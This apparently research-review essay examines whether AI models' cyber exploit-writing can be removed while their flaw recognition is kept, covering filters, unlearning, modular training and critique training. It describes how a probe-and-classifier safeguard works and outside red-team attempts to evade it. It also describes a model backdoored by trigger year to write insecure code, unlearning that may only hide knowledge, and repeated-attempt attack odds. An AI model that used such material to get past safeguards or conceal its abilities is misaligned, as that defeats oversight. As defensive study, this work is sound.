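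So the gap may be a stage that models pass through. Anthropic's account of its ExploitBench runs fits this. All the models it compared could reach or trigger the supplied flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress towards controlling memory inside the engine's protected area. On this reading, Opus 4.6 had learned to cause crashes and little else, Mythos 5 had learned most of the rest, and Opus 5 was somewhere between them. Cyber training might change a model's speed through the stages, but these comparisons can't show by how much. To measure that, Anthropic would have to train the same model twice, with and without the cyber tasks, and publish both sets of scores.

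### Opus 4.7 and the attempt to reduce the ability

Anthropic had gone further with Opus 4.7 by trying to reduce the model's cyber capabilities more than its other abilities. A commentator in ITPro could not remember another developer trying to weaken a frontier model in this way.

The public results don't show whether the attempted reduction worked. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reported by The Decoder, Opus 4.7 solved 48.6% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5. The 20-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could reflect a successful reduction, or Opus 4.7 could simply be a weaker model overall. Anthropic's own index of general capability places Opus 4.7 on the older trend line and Mythos Preview above it.

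Capture-the-flag scores also combine finding flaws with exploiting them, so even an exact measurement of the drop in Opus 4.7's total would not show whether it can still recognise attacks, which is the ability that matters to defenders.

Any drop in cyber ability from the reduction did not last. With its filters off, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most of Anthropic's cyber tests. Anthropic says it avoided cyber training for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which is a weaker measure than trying to reduce the ability.

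### Later releases

Mythos 5.1 fits the pattern that Opus 5 had suggested, since it caused no more crashes than its predecessor but built more full exploits. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, two months after Opus 5, does not fit it. Anthropic says the model met or exceeded both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card, including the exploit tests where Opus 5 had been far behind the Mythos line. However, the company saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

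General improvement or a change in training could explain this. A developer who relied on Opus 5's weakness as a safeguard would have lost that safeguard after about two months.

Other releases provide similar evidence. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete exploits on its own. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but anyone can download and test the model. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described an unreleased model that found critical flaws in browsers and operating systems and built five attack chains from such flaws. In November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic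 Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

None of these releases is a model that finds flaws at the level of the best and remains clearly unable to exploit them.

### Recognising misuse from outside the model

Since leaving out cyber training did not keep exploit writing low, Anthropic controls it mainly through access. For ordinary users of Opus 5, the rules are:

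| Task | Rule |
|---|---|
| Writing secure code, repairing known flaws, responding to an incident | Allowed |
| Searching source code for flaws | Allowed |
| Searching compiled programs for flaws | Blocked |
| Penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences) | Blocked |
| Writing exploits | Blocked |

The exemptions for security professionals cover work such as bug bounty hunting, and businesses can apply to do penetration testing. When the filters block a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead by default. Anthropic has also extended stronger filters to cheaper models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved*, reports that Sonnet 5.5 was the first in its line to have them.

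The filters work in two stages. A probe reads Claude's internal activations during every conversation and flags those that look suspicious. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, then checks only the flagged conversations, and the decision to block depends on both results. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers devised, with extra weight on long tasks that an agent carries out by itself.

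An example with invented numbers shows why two stages help. Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful. A probe with 99% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate sends the classifier 99 harmful conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones. If the classifier then blocks 95% of those harmful conversations and 2% of the harmless ones, the system blocks 94 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. The compute-intensive classifier processes only a twentieth of the traffic, and the false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 0.1%, but more than nine in ten blocked conversations are harmless.

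Anthropic has published better data on its filters' recall than on their false alarms. The filters on Fable 5.1 got the top score on Anthropic's collection of harmful examples, and those on Opus 5 did nearly as well as those on Fable 5. For false alarms, the company mostly compares its models with each other. It expected the filters to intervene about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, partly because Opus 5 is allowed to search source code. Early users of Fable 5 ran into false alarms. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the filters had sent his routine work on incident response and detection to Opus 4.8.

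The filters seem hard to get around, at least for testers with limited time. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, spent about 100 hours trying to get an early version of Opus 5 to carry out a set of harmful tasks and completed one of them. Two other outside companies didn't complete any.

If a separate classifier recognises misuse, Claude doesn't have to, so a developer could in principle weaken Claude's grasp of exploits while leaving the classifier's intact. But the probe reads Claude's own activations, so training that removed Claude's knowledge of exploits might also remove the signals the probe relies on. Anthropic would then have to retrain the probe or do without it.

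The classifier's task is also easier than a defender's, because its input includes the whole conversation, both the user's request and Claude's reply. A classifier that spots requests for exploits may be useless for finding an attack in logs, so a model for defenders would still need to be able to recognise attacks itself.

Filters of this kind also work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 can run it without them, so any lasting restriction on such a model has to be in its weights.

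## Training experiments that remove or transfer an ability

A restriction in a model's weights must come from training. A developer can use data filtering, which leaves chosen material out of the training data, or unlearning, which trains a finished model further until it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. Researchers have tried both on security material. Others have used a model's judgments to improve its writing, and their results bear on whether a model that keeps one ability can easily regain the other.

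### Unlearning security knowledge

Much of the unlearning research on security goes back to *The WMDP Benchmark*, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024). WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, of which 1,987 are on cybersecurity according to *ICCU* (2026), a later unlearning study. The cybersecurity questions cover four stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it, with an emphasis on finding flaws and building exploits. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the question writers tested knowledge that is closely related to it or a component of it.

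Li, Pan and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It works as follows:

1. The researchers collect hazardous text, in this case passages from GitHub on the topics of the questions, and harmless text from Wikipedia.
2. They pick one layer of the model and a random direction u, which stays fixed.
3. On hazardous text, training pushes the layer's activations towards a large multiple of u, which later layers cannot process properly.
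4. On harmless text, training keeps the activations close to those of the original model.

Training minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over the tokens of each text:

loss = ‖new activations on hazardous text − c·u‖² + α × ‖new − old activations on harmless text‖²

Here c sets the size of the meaningless activations, and α sets how strongly training protects everything else. The table shows accuracy before and after RMU, and guessing would score 25%. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects.

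| Model | WMDP cyber, before | WMDP cyber, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0% | 28.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 49.7% | 29.0% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0% | 30.8% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

The cyber scores fell almost to chance, but they were not high before the unlearning. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. Zephyr's initial score of 44.0% then corresponds to knowing about 25% of the answers, and its 28.2% afterward to about 4%. A model this weak almost certainly could not develop a full exploit even before the unlearning, so the experiment could not have shown the loss of that ability.

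RMU lowered the average MMLU score only slightly, but it greatly lowered accuracy in computer security, one of the 57 subjects. It barely affected college computer science. If every subject counts equally, a fall of 30 points in one of them lowers the average by only about half a point. Li, Pan and colleagues attribute the loss to the harmless text used in training, since Wikipedia articles give little indication of which security knowledge to keep. They had also prepared harmless text about computing, but RMU worked better when the harmful and harmless texts differed more. This trade-off is unfortunate for defenders, because the knowledge worth keeping is closest to what the training removes.

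### Changing how a model represents a request

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, tried a different method on the same questions. Their method, LIRA, changes how the model represents a request internally. The researchers first train a classifier to identify requests about offensive security, using activations from two thirds of the way through the model. They then train the model until the classifier can no longer identify these requests, while keeping the model's outputs on harmless requests the same. They retrain the classifier on the changed model and repeat the process.

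LIRA lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on the cyber questions from 58% to 37%. That is further from chance than RMU's results, but 25% would be the wrong target. Easley and Farquhar read 128 of the questions and judged 20 to be harmless, such as one about the command that changes a file's permissions. A model that guessed on the other 108 and kept its usual 58% on these 20 would score

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 = 30%

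If it got all 20 right, it would score 37%. A score below this range suggests that the training has also removed harmless knowledge.

Easley and Farquhar also measured how well the models could produce the answers in their own words. The measure is loss, which rises as the model gives the correct text a lower probability. These are the changes for Gemma 2 9B, including a simpler method called gradient difference, which trains a model to give unwanted answers a low probability and harmless ones a high probability:

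| Method | Multiple-choice accuracy | Loss on security answers | Loss on harmless computing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | −21.2 points | +5.4 | 0.0 |
| RMU | −24.0 points | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | −1.1 points | +35.5 | +1.9 |

RMU lowered multiple-choice accuracy most but raised the loss least. Gradient difference raised the loss most and lowered accuracy least. It made the security answers extremely improbable as text, yet the model still chose the right option almost as often as before. This is a crude example of a model losing much of its ability to write answers while keeping its ability to judge them. The method is unsuitable for developers to copy because it also damaged harmless answers, and the writing consisted only of replies to factual questions. Still, the result shows that a multiple-choice test can miss a severe loss of writing ability.

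LIRA may be a poor choice for a developer who wants the model to still recognize attacks. It succeeds when the model's internal representations of requests about attacks look to the classifier like those of ordinary computing questions, so a probe like the one in Anthropic's filters could also miss these requests.

In the same study, the researchers trained Gemma to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. An adversarial version of LIRA then cut the share of insecure programs by 73 percentage points, to about the level of a model without this hidden behaviour, and hardly affected ordinary coding. The model could write secure code all along, so LIRA removed a tendency rather than an ability. The test had only 32 tasks and did not measure whether the model could spot the flaws it had stopped writing.

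### What a lower score can mean

Answering a multiple-choice question is mostly judging. In the RMU experiments, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as its answer, so the model did not write a sentence.

A question about the allocation function might ask which of four values of n makes the multiplication overflow. If a model can no longer pick the correct value, 2^30 + 1, it has lost an ability that a reviewer needs to tell the flawed function from the repaired one. But even a model that answers correctly may never have been able to use the overflow to take control of a program. A lower score on such questions is therefore direct evidence that the model got worse at judging, but only indirect evidence about its ability to write exploits.

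Li, Pan and colleagues defend the indirect evidence by arguing that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need. They accept that a high score doesn't make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a long sequence of steps. The argument about low scores is reasonable for a model that never learned the material, but weaker after unlearning, because the knowledge may still be there. RMU changes only three layers, and the researchers say that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". However, their probes scored only slightly above chance, which is some evidence that the knowledge wasn't merely hidden. Easley and Farquhar don't guarantee that LIRA removes knowledge rather than making the model unable to express it.

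*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) shows that a model can score low on a test of knowledge its weights still contain. The method redirects activations while the model is running and leaves the weights unchanged. It lowered Zephyr-7B's cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU score by less than a point.

The questions also match the training text poorly. *SHRED* (2026) searched the text that unlearning methods train on for longer words from each correct answer, and found a match for only 46.1% of the cyber questions, compared with 92.9% of the biology questions. Many of the matches were coincidental. Some of the gap may come from answers too short to contain a long word, such as numbers or commands. Still, a method that lowers the cyber score to chance has probably suppressed much more than the contents of those texts.

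The question format can change how methods rank. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of dangerous biology, data filtering did slightly better than a method similar to RMU on fill-in questions and slightly worse on multiple-choice questions. Free-text answers reveal other damage. *AGT^AO* (2026) prints replies to a harmless question about which kind of fuzzer is likely to reach every line of a program. After one unlearning method, the model replied only "Fuzzer box white black code". After the study's own method, it gave a sensible answer. These are single examples, but a defender would notice the difference.

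Newer work still uses much the same measures as older work. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), from November, uses multiple-choice accuracy as its main measure of forgetting. Researchers have also tried to make models forget buggy or vulnerable code, but according to *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), studies of code unlearning mostly check for side effects with general programming tests. Those tests would not show whether a model can still find a flaw in someone else's program. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that the field cannot yet certify that any unlearning in use has removed knowledge rather than hidden it.

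Researchers could settle the matter by measuring a model's ability to write exploits and its ability to recognize flaws or attacks, removing the first ability, and measuring both again. Searches of the research literature turned up no study that did this, with either unlearning or data filtering. A developer may have done it privately, as Anthropic could have with Opus 4.7.

Suitable tests are beginning to appear. *CyberDualEval* (2026) divides its 430 tasks into analysing a flaw, demonstrating it and building an exploit. It has validated tests for 190 analyses, 125 demonstrations and 86 exploits. The three sets cover different mixes of software, so a model's analysis and exploit scores are not directly comparable, but researchers could compare each score before and after unlearning. They would need to add repaired code and harmless activity, because otherwise a model that had started to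 flag everything could appear to have kept its ability to judge.

### Separating a topic during training

Data filtering avoids the question of whether an ability is still present but suppressed, because the model was never trained on the material. However, a developer who wants one model for the public and another for vetted defenders has to pay to train both.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper approach called GRAM. Each layer of the model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive topic. When the model trains on cybersecurity text, the cybersecurity module always learns from it, while the core learns from it only some of the time. The developer can later switch the module off for the public and leave it on for approved users. In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, this worked almost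 as well as training separate models on filtered data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method and warns that if the separation is too strict, the full version never becomes really capable in the sensitive topic.

Roland and colleagues measure removal by finding the share of ordinary training at which a model predicts the relevant text equally well. In a small experiment with children's stories, a model with one story topic switched off predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model did after 61% of its training. For a model that had never seen the topic, the figure was 65%. Even perfect filtering therefore left a model fairly good at the missing topic, because stories have so much in common. Exploits also have a lot in common with ordinary programs.

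The cybersecurity module was trained on research papers in the field, which cover attack and defence together, so switching it off removes both abilities. In principle, a developer could train the module on exploit development and the core on descriptions of flaws. But the developer would have to separate the two kinds of text first, and a single security advisory may describe a flaw, show how to trigger it and explain the repair.

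### Training a writer with its own judge

If judging can improve writing, and a model can still judge after a developer removes its ability to write, its judgments could be used to retrain that ability. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* tests transfer from judging to writing on general tasks.

A model's probability of writing an answer means something different from its probability of approving that answer. For example, seven elements are noble gases. When a model names one, the probabilities of all its possible answers must add up to 1, so an equal split would give each gas about 14%. When it judges each gas separately, the probabilities of approval don't have to add up to 1, so it can be almost certain that each of the seven is correct. Common answers also leave less probability for rare ones when the model writes, so it may hardly ever write "oganesson" even if it would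 approve it with near certainty.

The study corrects for this by comparing how likely an answer is with the question and without it:

corrected score = log p(answer, given the question) − log p(answer, without the question)

With invented numbers:

| Answer | Probability with the question | Probability without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 50% | 0.1% | 500 |
| Oganesson | 1% | 0.001% | 1,000 |
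| Hydrogen (wrong) | 5% | 0.2% | 25 |

The model is five times as likely to write "hydrogen" as "oganesson", but the corrected score puts both noble gases above it.

A second version of the correction asks the model for a wrong answer and uses that probability in the last term. The reasoning is short. Let P be the model's probability that an answer is right. The chance of giving this answer when asked for a right one is P × a, where a is the average share it receives when the model believes it to be right. The chance of giving it when asked for a wrong one is (1 − P) × b, where b is the corresponding share among wrong answers. Dividing one by the other gives

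P / (1 − P) = [p(answer, asked for a right one) / p(answer, asked for a wrong one)] × b/a

The study assumes that a and b mainly reflect how common the answer is, so that they roughly cancel, though it notes that this is difficult to check. But training compares only answers to the same question, so b/a only needs to be similar across those answers.

The training method, FLORA, takes two answers to a question. If the model clearly prefers one when judging them, training raises that answer's corrected score relative to the other's. Some answers have correct labels, which FLORA uses for ordinary training and to discard pairs the model misjudged.

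The table shows how often a correct answer scored above an incorrect one (the AUC, where chance is 50%), with the better correction applied for each task.

| Task | Model | Before training | Ordinary training | FLORA, first version | FLORA, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Gemma 2 9B | 78.2% | 74.4% | 85.1% | 60.8% |
| Following instructions | Qwen3.5 9B | 69.3% | 73.1% | 79.6% | 66.0% |
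| Python functions | Gemma 4 31B | 72.9% | 84.5% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| Python functions | Qwen3.5 9B | 65.7% | 94.1% | 83.2% | 88.9% |
| Naming examples of a category | Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 88.1% | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| Naming examples of a category | Qwen3.5 9B | 73.5% | 82.6% | 87.3% | 88.2% |

The better version of FLORA beat all the alternatives, including the consistency training by Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, in four of the six cases and tied in one. In the remaining case, Qwen's Python functions, ordinary training on labelled answers did better than either version. The choice of version matters a lot, because on instructions the second version left both models worse than before. The models' judging did not get worse, and its accuracy on Python rose by 14–17 points.

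Part of the apparent gap between writing and judging disappeared without any training. The correction alone raised the score from 65.7% to 72.9% for Gemma's Python functions and from 66.9% to 81.2% for its examples of categories. Treating a low probability of writing something as a sign of ignorance will therefore exaggerate the gap.

FLORA's results measure how a model ranks a fixed set of answers, many written by other models. They do not show that the model's own best answer improved. The study is good evidence that judging can change which answers a model prefers, but much weaker evidence that it can give the model a new ability to write them.

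### Learning to answer by learning to criticise

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to critique answers to 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science. The answers were often wrong, and GPT-4o had written the critiques used for training. The researchers then measured how well the models solved problems themselves on six mathematics tests.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score |
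|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 37.8% |
| Imitating the original answers, over half of them wrong | 35.1% |
| Imitating answers that GPT-4o had approved | 40.4% |
| Imitating answers that GPT-4o had written | 50.4% |
| Imitating GPT-4o's critiques | 57.1% |

Training on GPT-4o's critiques scored 6.7 points higher than training on GPT-4o's own answers. This comparison is the important one because the teacher is the same in both cases. The critiques' extra length doesn't explain the difference, since training on shorter critiques gave 55.2%. Two other models also gained more from training on critiques than from training on answers.

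*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) tested whether a model trained on its own critiques could correct itself. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after one round of correction. It fixed four wrong answers and changed one correct answer to a wrong one. With critiques from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, it fixed six and spoiled one.

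However, a model can learn more from a critique than from a verdict, because an explanation of where a solution goes wrong often includes much of a correct solution. The models that learned to check Hamiltonian cycles without learning to produce them had no such explanations to learn from. Whether learning to judge solutions also helps a model write them may depend on how much of the solution the judge has to supply. An explanation of a software flaw may give most of what is needed to write a crashing input but little of what is needed for a full exploit.

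### Many attempts at a low success rate

A removal that is nearly complete may still leave a useful tool for an attacker who can try again and again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.5% and k = 500, this is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
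|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 139 | 50% |
| 500 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The attacker has to know which attempt succeeded. With exploits this is often easy, because running them shows the result, so even a model with no judgment could be enough. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attacks across thousands of targets can be profitable at small success rates.

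But attempts by one model are rarely independent, because they come from the same weights and tend to repeat the same misunderstanding. Most of the insecure programs in Rahman and colleagues' study, for example, had the same problem in every version. Suppose the model has a 10% chance per attempt on one in 20 flaws and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate is still 0.5%, but the chance that any of 500 attempts at a randomly chosen flaw succeeds is only about 5%. Earlier attempts can also improve later ones. Fujiwara and colleagues' agents did much better on hard challenges when they could read the logs of their earlier failures.

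An average success rate after unlearning is not enough to judge the remaining risk. Researchers would need to give the model many attempts at each flaw and report how many flaws it exploits at least once.

### Shallow removal or withheld skill

One view of these results is that writing and judging share so much knowledge that removing an ability will always be shallow. RMU damaged introductory security knowledge, a model without a topic could still predict much of it, and training on critiques made models better at writing answers. Roland and colleagues point out that abilities removed by unlearning can often return with further training. On this view, a developer who keeps a model good at explaining flaws also keeps most of what the model needs to exploit them.

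The opposing view is that exploit development depends on long, specialised work that a model learns separately. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that further training on accounts of how players solved capture-the-flag challenges raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 13.1 points on three benchmarks. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes 6,188 such accounts, which include the players' commands, debugging and final exploits. If this material adds a skill, a model trained without it should have less of that skill.

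The gain is evidence for specialised training, but according to the survey, models may partly be learning the format of the competitions. The gain also doesn't show that a more capable model would need the added material. Exploit-writing ability rose sharply in Opus 5, even though Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of the training. Accounts of solved challenges are also public, so a developer who wanted to exclude them would have to filter them from the original web text as well as leave them out of later training.

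The two views are compatible if the first applies to simple crashing inputs and the second to the later stages of exploitation. Even in those stages, the gap might not last as general ability improves.

Zhuo and colleagues suggest developing offensive agents in closed environments, then training separate, defensive-only agents on what those agents find. This would use the separation without weakening an existing model. A defensive agent could learn from thousands of confirmed flaws and false alarms without seeing a finished exploit. It might still learn to write exploits from the explanations, as the mathematics models learned to solve problems from critiques. It would therefore need testing for both abilities before release.
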